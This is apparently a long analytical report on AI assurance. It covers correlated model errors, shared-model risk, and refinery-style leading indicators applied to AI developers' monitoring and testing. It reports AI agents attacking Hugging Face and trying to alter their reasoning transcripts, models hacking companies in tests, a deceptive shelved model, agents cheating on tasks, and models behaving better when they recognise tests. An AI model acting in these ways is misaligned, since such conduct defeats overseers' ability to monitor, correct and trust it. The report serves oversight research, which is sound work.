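Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict is also weak evidence that models share a flaw. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might choose the same one. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and in some cases they agreed because the question was flawed.

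Still, bad questions alone can't easily explain the pattern, because agreement depends on how the models are related. Among the 349 models, sharing a base architecture was associated with about 8 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing a developer with about 7. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared architecture and developer. This makes it harder for a company to find two good models that make different mistakes.

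Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned image and language models for different tasks and tested whether a base model that did badly on one task also did badly on others. Li and Sarna work for the insurer Munich Re, which has an interest in losses that occur together. The paper concludes that the combined risk is substantial when models share a base, an algorithm or training data. Its measure compares average error rates, so it shows that a weak base can affect many products, but not that those products will fail at the same time.

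Choosing a checker from another family of models helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. They measured how often two models both accept a false claim, which is the case where a second opinion gives no warning. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

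p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%, and removing the correlation entirely would reduce it to 4%. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. A checker's accuracy may therefore matter more than how much it differs from the model it checks.

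Using simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Adding more checkers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

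Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test misses errors when both models accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. On three of the study's datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, but the test could prove only 2–11% false.

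### When 67 models are all wrong

In 2026, the TeckNexus trade article *Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety* reported that a study of 67 frontier models had found that they increasingly fail together. The article doesn't name a paper, but the number of models and the subject match Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026).

Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 competition mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

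The prediction can fail because the rate at which pairs of models fail together doesn't determine the rate for the whole group. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. A buyer who wants to know how often all the models fail together has to count those cases directly.

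Whether all the models failed together depended heavily on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, there was none that all 52 models got wrong, since with that many models at least one usually picks the right option. When Chen removed the options from 79 science questions, every model failed on the same 10. Most real work also has no options to choose from.

Some of the 17 mathematics failures are probably not real. The best single model solved 84% of these problems, but DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 model solved 97% of the full set of 500. R1 therefore missed about 14 of the 500, fewer than the 17 of 330 that all 67 models supposedly missed. Grading errors or answers that were cut off might explain the difference. Chen had already corrected one grading fault that marked down models that wrote long answers.

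Chen's claim that models are *increasingly* failing together also goes beyond the measurements. The gap between actual and predicted failures grew as the number of models in the analysis increased from 2 to 67, which does not show a trend over time. An earlier version of the analysis put the gap at 32 times, which Chen traced to the wrong kind of correlation and corrected to about 2.5 times.

Even so, if all the models fail on the same 5% of problems, no voting system that selects one of their answers can be more than 95% accurate. In a smaller test, majority votes among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three, because the weaker two could outvote it.

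### What gets lost along the supply chain

Many products combine several companies' models. A hiring tool may use one firm's software to read a scanned CV, another's to extract the applicant's experience, and a third's to predict success in the job. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, studied what happens when the last company has to explain a rejection but can't look inside the other two companies' models.

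In Hopkins and colleagues' set-up, each company estimates which inputs most affected its own model and passes this explanation along the chain. The last company multiplies the explanations together. Every estimate contains a small error, and the researchers proved that the final error can grow exponentially with the number of links. If each link multiplied the error by 1.5, the first company's error would be about five times as large by the end of a five-company chain, and each later company would have added its own error.

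Simulations with small neural networks and artificial data showed the same trend. Longer and wider chains gave less accurate explanations, and a person who followed such an explanation to change the decision would have had to change more than necessary. The numbers don't apply to commercial products, which rarely pass on explanations in this form. But the cause is general: each company relies on a summary from the one before it and has no easy way to check it.

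In a second study, Hopkins and colleagues examined what happens when the first developer builds a particular kind of fairness into its model. A company that fine-tuned the model could undo that fairness, but then found it harder to meet its own goals. So a property that a developer builds in does not reliably reach the final product, but it can limit what others can do.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) proposes auditing the whole chain of connected systems as well as the individual models. It gives the hypothetical example of a mental health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a response. The employee ends up with a formal report on file. Each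 part may have done its job, so testing the parts separately might not reveal the problem.

The proposal rests on argument and has not been tested. Its main difficulty is access, because usually no single party, not even the company whose name is on the product, can see every component. The chain can also change while it is running, as when an AI agent chooses its own tools for each task, so an auditor would have examined only one of many possible chains. Auditors would need the right to collect records from every company involved, and Neumann and Singh's examples suggest there could be many.

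### One hundred services and one model

An example with invented numbers illustrates the danger of a shared model. Suppose 100 services each face a 1% chance per month of a serious fault in the model behind them. They could all use separate models with unrelated faults, or all use the same one. In the middle row of the table, the models are separate, but a weakness they all share accounts for a tenth of each one's risk.

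| | Average number failing per month | Months with no failure | Months when all 100 fail | Chance that all 100 fail at once within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 1 | 37% | Practically none | Practically zero |
| Separate models, a tenth of the risk shared | 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 6% |
| One shared model | 1 | 99% | 1% | 45% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row. With separate models, about one service fails in a typical month, and its customers can often switch to one of the other 99. With one shared model, usually nothing fails, but in 1% of months all 100 services fail together and customers have no alternative. The shared model would also look safer for a long time, because it has an 89% chance of getting through its first year without a failure, while the separate models would almost certainly have had several.

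The middle row is probably the most realistic for products built on different companies' models, given how often those models make the same mistakes. But the figure of a tenth is a guess, because the studies measured wrong answers to test questions, and nobody has measured how much of the risk of a serious fault is shared by different models.

Financial authorities have worried about this for several years, having seen in 2008 what happens when many banks rely on the same credit ratings. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) about dependence on a few suppliers. It also warned that firms using the same models and data could start to trade, lend and set prices in similar ways. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned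 that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk when lending. It added that an outage at a major supplier could disrupt many firms at once if they couldn't switch quickly.

Some evidence of concentration supported these warnings. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three most commonly named model providers accounted for 44% of all those named. But the warnings were about what could happen, not about a crisis that a shared AI model had already caused.

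Sharing a model can also have benefits. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. When 20 employers each used a different language model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That figure would have been 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model for the same job. But when each employer had one job to fill and kept making offers until somebody accepted, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the employers shared a model. The best candidates got several offers, took the one they wanted and left the rest open to others. The employers did worse, because the shared model's mistakes led them all to reject the same good applicants.

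### Repairing everyone at once

A developer whose model runs behind 100 services can also fix them all at once. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. A large developer can probably also afford better testing and monitoring than 100 small ones, so the shared model's monthly risk might be well below 1%.

The difference could be large. Suppose a small company takes 30 days to find and fix a fault in its separate model, while the shared model's developer takes one day. With separate models, an average of one service develops a fault each month, causing 30 days of faulty service. With the shared model, there is a 1% chance each month that 100 services fail for a day, which averages one day of faulty service a month. The worst month is still much worse with the shared model, but customers as a whole spend far less time with a faulty service.

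This argument works best when harm builds up slowly and somebody notices the fault early. It is much weaker when most of the damage comes in the first few hours, or when the fault looks like normal operation. Having one company in charge doesn't speed up the repair of a flaw nobody has detected, and 100 separate developers would have had 100 chances to notice something odd.

Repairing a flaw can also cause damage, since it means changing the model. Hopkins and colleagues point out that such changes can break the products built on a model, and that the companies using it may be unable to reverse them. The developer can reduce this risk by trying an update on a few customers first, but this leaves the rest exposed to the flaw for longer. If a fault is so serious that the model must be switched off, all 100 services need a replacement on the same day.

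Central repair also reaches only the services that run on the developer's copy of the model. It does not fix a model that a hospital has downloaded and fine-tuned, or a student model that has already learned from the faulty teacher. To fix those models, someone has to know that they exist and where they came from. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and their training data, since a student's data can look harmless.

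## Signs that assurance is weakening

A flaw that nobody can see in a model's training data may still show up in another measurement before it does harm, if people are tracking the right one. Managers at BP's Texas City oil refinery tracked how often workers got hurt. By that measure, the refinery seemed to be doing better than ever in March 2005, when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

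### A refinery with its best injury rate ever

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the accident to a distillation tower that operators were restarting after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158. The liquid overflowed through a vent system from the 1950s that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapour caught fire. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, and BP had placed the closest one 121 feet from the vent.

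An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls. It is a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. In July 2004 managers at the Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining, but other measurements were getting worse. Leaks and other accidental releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase far too large to be chance. Better reporting can also raise such a count, but the refinery's plan for 2005 listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" among its main risks. The share of process-safety tasks completed fell from 95% to 79%, below the 90% target.

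The process safety manager said that this share had been falling since 2003, when BP stopped counting it towards bonuses. Staff apparently gave it less attention once it no longer affected their pay. The link to bonuses also casts some doubt on the earlier 95%, because consultants found that people at the refinery tended to tick off safety tasks and then forget about them.

The same consultants surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 and reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The site's business plan of 15 March 2005 included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the head of the site told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

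The injury rate also discouraged people from acting on the other evidence. BP's vice president for refining safety said that executives had considered intervening at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Relying on the same measure also misled federal workplace inspectors, who concentrated on sites with high injury rates and carried out few thorough inspections of process safety.

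BP then set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, according to Izundu in an oil industry journal. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a long period without an accident may only make people complacent.

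### From injury rates to leading indicators

Lagging indicators, such as injury counts, change only after harm has occurred, while leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, change beforehand. The same measurement can be either, depending on the harm. For example, a leak is a late sign that a pipe was in poor condition, but an early sign of an explosion.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *Developing process safety indicators*, a guide for chemical plants, in 2006. In the United States, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union jointly write a standard for such indicators. The standard was based on definitions that the Center for Chemical Process Safety had published in December 2007. According to the board, the union left the committee in August 2009 because it thought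 the membership was unbalanced. The trade association finished the standard in April 2010, and a board summary dates the third edition to April 2021.

The standard has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover events that did some damage, measured by injuries, cost or the size of the release. Companies report these publicly. Tier 3 covers challenges to a safety system, such as a relief valve having to open. Tier 4 covers management failures, such as missed inspections. Companies use Tiers 3 and 4 internally, so the public sees mainly the lagging indicators.

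The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that a single site probably has too few Tier 1 and 2 events for the count to mean much. Suppose a refinery averages two such events a year, and its true rate then doubles to four. It still has a 24% chance of reporting two or fewer in the next year. A refinery whose rate has not changed has a 14% chance of reporting four or more. Tier 3 and 4 events are more common, so a change in their rate should show sooner. But the standard lets companies define these measurements differently, which makes companies hard to compare.

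There is little evidence that leading indicators predict accidents. *Scoping Review of the Effectiveness of Leading Indicators for Improving Safety Outcomes* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) examined 48 studies of workplace safety. In 27 of them, better results on at least some leading indicators went with better safety outcomes. The result was unclear in 20 and negative in one. None was a controlled experiment, and the reviewers judged 41 of the 48 to have a moderate or high risk of bias. Seventeen studies looked at workplaces at a single point in time, so they can't show that the indicator changed first.

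Most of the studies counted ordinary workplace injuries and accidents, and construction was the most common industry. A measurement that predicts falls from scaffolding may not predict an explosion, and assuming that it does would repeat BP's mistake. *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues, 2019) found little empirical research on process safety indicators and reported that nobody had yet demonstrated the expected connection between leading and lagging indicators. An earlier review, *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, 2016), had also found no "silver bullet".

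Leading indicators are still useful, but a bad reading is a reason to look more closely, not yet a forecast. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that organisations may currently get the most value from tailoring indicators to their own setting and using them to check that their main controls still work. An AI developer can do that without knowing how to predict accidents.

### What a developer can measure about its own controls

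Carlucci and colleagues recommend several measurements for a company whose AI agents write code for its own systems. Nobody has tested whether these measurements predict accidents in AI companies, but each one concerns a safeguard that people rely on.

The share of AI activity that a company monitors can fall without anyone switching off a monitor. For example, if a company monitors 95,000 of its agents' 100,000 weekly sessions, and staff start a project that adds 90,000 unmonitored ones each week, the share falls from 95% to 50%. A high overall share can also hide a dangerous gap. In July 2026, OpenAI was monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the test in which agents attacked Hugging Face. A company therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of work, starting with the most dangerous.

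The time from alert to intervention should be measured until the activity stops, since an agent can go on doing damage while somebody reads the alert. A median can hide the delay that matters most. If staff stop nine problems in 10 minutes each and a tenth takes them 10 hours, the median is still 10 minutes. The figures should also include alerts after which staff stopped nothing, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. Carlucci and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their agents' sessions after the sessions end. A monitor's warning about code may then arrive after the company has adopted it.

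Code changes per reviewer show whether human review is keeping up with the agents. If ten reviewers share 500 changes a week, each has about 48 minutes per change in a 40-hour week. If agents raise the total to 2,000, each has 12 minutes, even though company policy still requires human review and every change has a signature. Twelve minutes may be enough if the changes are smaller or automatic checks catch the simple mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues suggest also checking a sample of completed reviews to find out.

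An exception is permission to depart from a rule, such as letting an agent work outside its isolated environment for one project. How long exceptions stay open is often more informative than how many there are, because the number rises naturally as a company takes on more projects. If staff granted an exception for two weeks and it is still open a year later, it has probably become the normal way of working. Overdue exceptions are one of the few forms of normalization of deviance that a company can count.

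Anomalies that staff close without finding a cause are harder to count honestly. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies investigate odd behaviour systematically instead of treating it as a risk they already accept. BP did not do this with its Texas City tower. The liquid had risen above the range of the gauge in more than three quarters of the tower's restarts over the previous five years, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, but operators did not report it and managers did not look at the computer records. There had also been eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

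If a company rewards staff simply for closing anomalies, they will close many of them, whether or not they have found the cause. The company would learn more by tracking the share of closed anomalies whose cause a second person has confirmed. This share can't reach 100%, because some anomalies in large neural networks will never have a known cause, but a steady fall would suggest that staff are getting used to leaving anomalies unexplained.

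Outsiders see almost none of these figures. Carlucci and colleagues note that current AI regulation does not generally require them, and that publishing them in full could reveal weaknesses to attackers. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor who keeps it confidential. The auditor would also need to check how the company defines each measurement, because a company can improve a figure most easily by changing what it counts.

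### Signs in the test results

Evaluation awareness is an unusual warning sign because it can make other results look better. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its developer will measure a rate of 4%. If the next version recognises four fifths, the measured rate will fall to 1%, even though the agent breaks the rules just as often in real use.

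A developer who knew exactly which tests the model had recognised as tests could correct for this by looking only at the others. But testers often learn this from the model's written reasoning, and the model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. A rise in remarks about being tested may also be harmless, since the tests may simply look artificial, and a model that notices this may still behave the same way in tests and in real use. The developer can check by making the tests more realistic and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

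Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Shorter or less readable reasoning may have a harmless cause, since a more capable model may need fewer written steps. Even then, any safety case that depends on reading the model's reasoning loses some of its evidence.

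Investigators can also struggle to get reliable evidence after an incident. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Manning of GovAI said that agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to modify the transcripts of their reasoning. Manning's colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

Chan also questioned whether the evaluations that companies publish represent how they use the models themselves. Models used inside a company may run without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. A growing difference between the conditions of published tests and those of internal use is therefore a warning sign. Outsiders can't easily see this difference, but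 a developer can compare the safeguards that were on in each setting.

Testers may also feel uneasy about something no test measures, as some did about GPT-4o before OpenAI released the sycophantic version. A company could ask every tester, before each release, how worried they are and what they expect to go wrong, and then compare the answers with what happens. After a dozen releases it would know whether its testers' unease predicts problems. Two companies' frameworks contain something similar, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Nvidia's describes interviews with engineering teams to pick up early signs of risk, and xAI's allows for surveys of employees.

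A survey only helps if somebody acts on it. BP had the consultants' report on its workers' fears two months before the explosion, and the site's managers accepted the findings. Researchers disagree about how much weight such surveys deserve. All five studies of safety culture or climate in the 2024 review found that better scores went with fewer accidents or injuries, but Swuste and colleagues say research has produced no conclusive evidence linking a company's safety culture to its safety.

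### What the public can see

Outsiders can follow independent tests of a company's released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by early December 2026. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes comparisons between models more reasonable. One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

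A developer whose agents cheat more with each new model has a problem that its customers should know about. Low cheating rates are less informative, partly because models may behave differently when they recognize a test and partly because the tests cover released models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran mostly on an unreleased model. A good result for the public version could therefore mislead people about a company's internal risks, just as BP's injury rate misled its executives about the risk of explosions.

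Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. In November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. At a rate of 0.3%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and about three quarters of the participants never succeeded. A rise in the success rate from one model to the next would be a fairly clear public sign that a developer's safeguards were getting weaker, as long as the contest had not become harder on the models.

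Anyone can spot a late system card by comparing its date with the model's release date. To tell whether a card has become thinner, a reader can check which tests from the previous card are missing. Page counts are less useful, since a minor update may need only a short card, and a developer may leave out details that would help an attacker. A late card may not break a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Google DeepMind's framework listed the dangers the company tracked but did not commit it to publishing system cards. People are already using the model by the time a late card appears, so the delay is more useful as a warning about the company's next release.

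Some departures of safety staff are ordinary turnover. A safety team of 50 people that loses 15% of its staff in a normal year has about a 27% chance of losing three or more people in at least one month, which reporters could easily describe as an exodus. Departures mean more when people give specific reasons, when several who worked on the same problem leave, or when the company doesn't replace them. At its Texas City refinery, BP had cut the central training staff from 28 to eight. That cut was a better sign than any individual resignation, because it meant the refinery had lost the capacity to do part of its safety work.

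External ratings of safety frameworks are most useful for spotting changes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve companies a median score of 18%. It also calculated that a company combining the best practice found among the twelve on each point would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The largest difference was in governance, such as board oversight and internal audit, where the median was 20% and the best combined score was 75%. Other industries already have methods for governance, so not knowing how to do it is a poor excuse for a low score. Methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may not exist yet, and the best combined score for risk analysis was only 39%.

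A falling score has an innocent explanation too, since a company can simplify its public document while strengthening what it does internally.

### Learning or giving way

xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of their safety frameworks while researchers were scoring them for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The paper compares the wording of the old and new versions.

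| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to tests by external red teams | The company "may" give vetted red teams fuller versions of its publications |
| xAI: telling the police | It will notify them immediately | It "may" notify them |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | It will update them through red-teaming and revised threat models | It may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
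| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold that mentions doubling the 2020–2024 pace | A threshold that mentions "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who decides | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

Neither company published a clear justification for these changes. Some could be harmless. A company may not want to rewrite the document each time it reorganises its councils, and an example such as "doubling" may have been too crude. But it is hard to think of a safety finding that would make outside testing less necessary or a measurable threshold less useful. All the later versions also give the companies more discretion, which makes it harder to show that they have broken a commitment.

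Anthropic's revision of February 2026 was a bigger change but better documented. The company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally and published extensive reasons. Some people argue, with some justification, that rigid commitments distort risk assessment. If a high test result automatically stops a company's work, its staff are under pressure not to get one. BP's experience with bonuses suggests that people respond to such pressure. But a company that can decide each time whether to pause will make the decision when it has the most to lose by pausing.

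Barkett and colleagues' test distinguishes learning from decay by whether revisions follow safety findings or competitors' releases. The test is hard to apply because rivals release models so often. Gray Swan published reports on five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 10 and 18 November 2026. With releases that frequent, almost any revision will come soon after a rival's new model, whatever prompted the revision.

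The test works better if one starts from the safety findings, which are rarer, and checks whether the company responded to a serious incident or worrying test result by tightening the rule that failed. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face attack with its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which is fairly good evidence of learning. If a company loosens a rule, readers can look for the finding behind the change and check whether it supports the specific new wording. Anthropic's published reasons make this check possible, but xAI's and Google DeepMind's revisions give readers much less information.

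Some frameworks take competitors' behaviour into account. A later version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. In one version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Each company's reasoning is sensible on its own, but if several companies have such rules, one that lowers its standards gives the others grounds to lower theirs, and standards can fall across the industry without any safety finding.

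### A model that OpenAI held back

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

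Under the refinery standard, this would be a Tier 3 event, a challenge to a safety system. When a relief valve opens as designed, it shows that the valve works and that the pressure was too high. OpenAI's release check stopped a model even though this hurt the company, which is better evidence that the check is real than any number of models passing it. But OpenAI had trained a model that behaved worse than the company's own standards allow, and had apparently not corrected this until shortly before the planned release.

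A single case can't show which of these matters more. If OpenAI's checks stop more models, its training may be getting worse or its standards may be getting stricter. If they never stop another, the company may have fixed the problem or loosened its standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An outsider could learn a good deal by comparing the two models' results on the same alignment tests, with the same pass marks, and an auditor inside the company could ask for that comparison.

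### The signs side by side

The lead times in the table are rough guesses, because nobody has measured them for AI. The measurements at Texas City got worse over about two years, while OpenAI's staff saw their first signs of trouble less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. AI developers change their models and tools much faster than a refinery changes its equipment, so the shorter estimates are probably more realistic.

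| Sign | What it would mean | Innocent explanation | Who can see it | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of activity monitored | AI use is growing faster than oversight | The new activity is low-risk | Developer, auditor | Weeks to months |
| Longer time from alert to intervention | Staff will act too late | A few cases were unusually difficult | Developer, auditor | Days to months |
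| More code changes per reviewer | Reviewers approve code they haven't really checked | Changes are smaller, or automatic checks are better | Developer, auditor | Months |
| More exceptions, or older ones | Departures from the rules have become normal | The company has more projects or keeps better records | Developer, auditor | Months to years |
| More anomalies closed without a cause | Staff have got used to not knowing | Monitors are catching more trivial oddities | Developer, auditor | Weeks to years |
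| Rising evaluation awareness | Test results look better than real behaviour | The tests look artificial, but the model behaves the same anyway | Developer, outside testers | Weeks to months |
| Reasoning that is harder to read | Monitors are losing evidence | The model needs fewer written steps | Developer, outside testers with access | Months |
| Testers' unease | The tests miss something | People dislike an unfamiliar style | Developer | Days to weeks |
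| Worse results in independent tests | Safeguards or behaviour are getting worse | The test has become harder | Public | Weeks to months |
| Weaker framework without a safety finding behind it | Competition is eroding standards | The old rule was unworkable, or internal rules are stricter | Public | Months to years |
| Lower external rating | Commitments have become vaguer | The company simplified its document, or the raters changed their criteria | Public | Months to years |
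| Late or thinner system card | The company is rushing or hiding its safety work | The update was minor, or details would help attackers | Public | None for this model, months for the next |
| Departures of safety staff | The company ignores warnings or is losing expertise | Ordinary turnover | Staff at once, the public later | Months |
| A release check stops a model | Training is producing worse behaviour | The check is working, or the standard has become stricter | Developer, and the public if the company announces it | Weeks to months |

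## How much a warning proves and when to act on it

Almost every sign that assurance is weakening also has an innocent explanation. To judge how much a sign proves, people need to know how often it appears when nothing is wrong. Nobody has measured that for frontier AI, so the numbers in the examples below are illustrative, but the method would work with real ones.

### A thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1,000 test tasks and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the tests are independent and the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. At a rate of 0.3% that chance is about 5%, so the tests rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, n tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n at that confidence level.

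At 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that. The developer would need 30 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a limit of one in ten million per year, which testing alone could never support, and relies instead on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

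The 3/n rule also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. Evaluation awareness breaks this assumption. If an agent recognises 800 of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 200 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

| The 1,000 clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures in 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and realistic | 0.3% | 30,000 |
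| The agent recognised 800 and behaved well in those regardless | 1.5% | 150,000 |
| Near-copies of 20 scenarios, worth about 20 tests | 14% | 1.4 million |
| The agent recognised all of them and behaved well regardless | No limit | No limit |

In the last case, another million tests wouldn't help. A developer rarely knows how many of the tests its model recognised, so it can't be sure which row applies. A failed test is easier to interpret because it shows that the model can misbehave, whether or not the model suspected it was being tested.

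Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI companies' safety frameworks have mostly ignored this kind of uncertainty. They reviewed five frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025. None set out a way to estimate probabilities, and none adequately allowed for a test missing a dangerous ability. The frameworks promised safeguards for models that "reach" a threshold, but the companies could only promise them for models they had assessed as reaching it. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they have overlooked a danger, and point out that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt.

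Nobody can check a framework that contains no numbers the way Feynman checked the NASA managers' estimate for the shuttle. Their estimate was far too optimistic, but he could compare it with the record of earlier rockets.

### What one alarm proves

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any month that a developer's assurance has failed. A warning sign, such as a jump in unexplained anomalies, appears in 70% of months when assurance has failed and 10% of months when it is sound.

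Assurance has failed in 50 of 1,000 months, and the sign appears in 35 of those 50. It also appears in 95 of the 950 sound months. Assurance has therefore failed in 35 of the 130 months with the sign, so seeing the sign raises the chance of failure from 5% to about 27%. The sign is still more likely to be a false alarm than a true one. When the sign is absent, the chance falls to 1.7%.

A second sign with the same error rates raises the chance of failure from 27% to about 72% if it is independent of the first, but does not change it if it only repeats the first. Two monitors that run on the same model may raise the same false alarm, and two newspaper stories may come from one leaked email. Many pairs of signs are partly independent. For example, if, when the first sign appears, the second also appears in 85% of failed months and 50% of sound ones, seeing both gives a chance of about 39%.

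The result depends heavily on how often the sign appears when nothing is wrong.

| Sound months in which the sign appears | Chance of failure after one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 30% | 11% | 22% |

A developer can estimate this rate by investigating every alarm and recording what it finds. If staff close alarms without finding the cause, nobody will know which ones were false. The 70% is harder to estimate, because real failures are rare. A developer could plant faults in its systems and count how many its monitors catch, but the planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

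### When to stop

Whether 27% justifies a pause depends on the losses from being wrong. Let C be the loss from a needless pause and L the loss that a pause would prevent if assurance has failed. If the chance of failure is p, the average loss is pL from carrying on and (1 − p)C from pausing. Pausing has the lower average loss when p is above C/(C + L).

If a needless pause costs $20 million, the stopping point varies with L as follows.

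| Loss a pause would prevent | Stop when the chance of failure exceeds | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | Wait for a second independent sign |
| $180 million | 10% | Pause after one sign |
| $2 billion | 1% | Stay paused even in a quiet month |

In the middle row, the developer should pause after a single sign even though 73% of such pauses will be needless. In the last row, the alarm makes no difference, because a month without one still leaves a 1.7% chance of failure. If the possible loss is that large, the developer needs better evidence of safety before it runs the system.

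The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. If outsiders bear nine tenths of the $180 million, a developer that counts only its own share will not stop until the chance of failure exceeds 53%. It would wait for a second sign, even though the public would want it to stop after the first. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the same point about safety precautions in general: many people share the benefits, but the company that slows down bears the cost.

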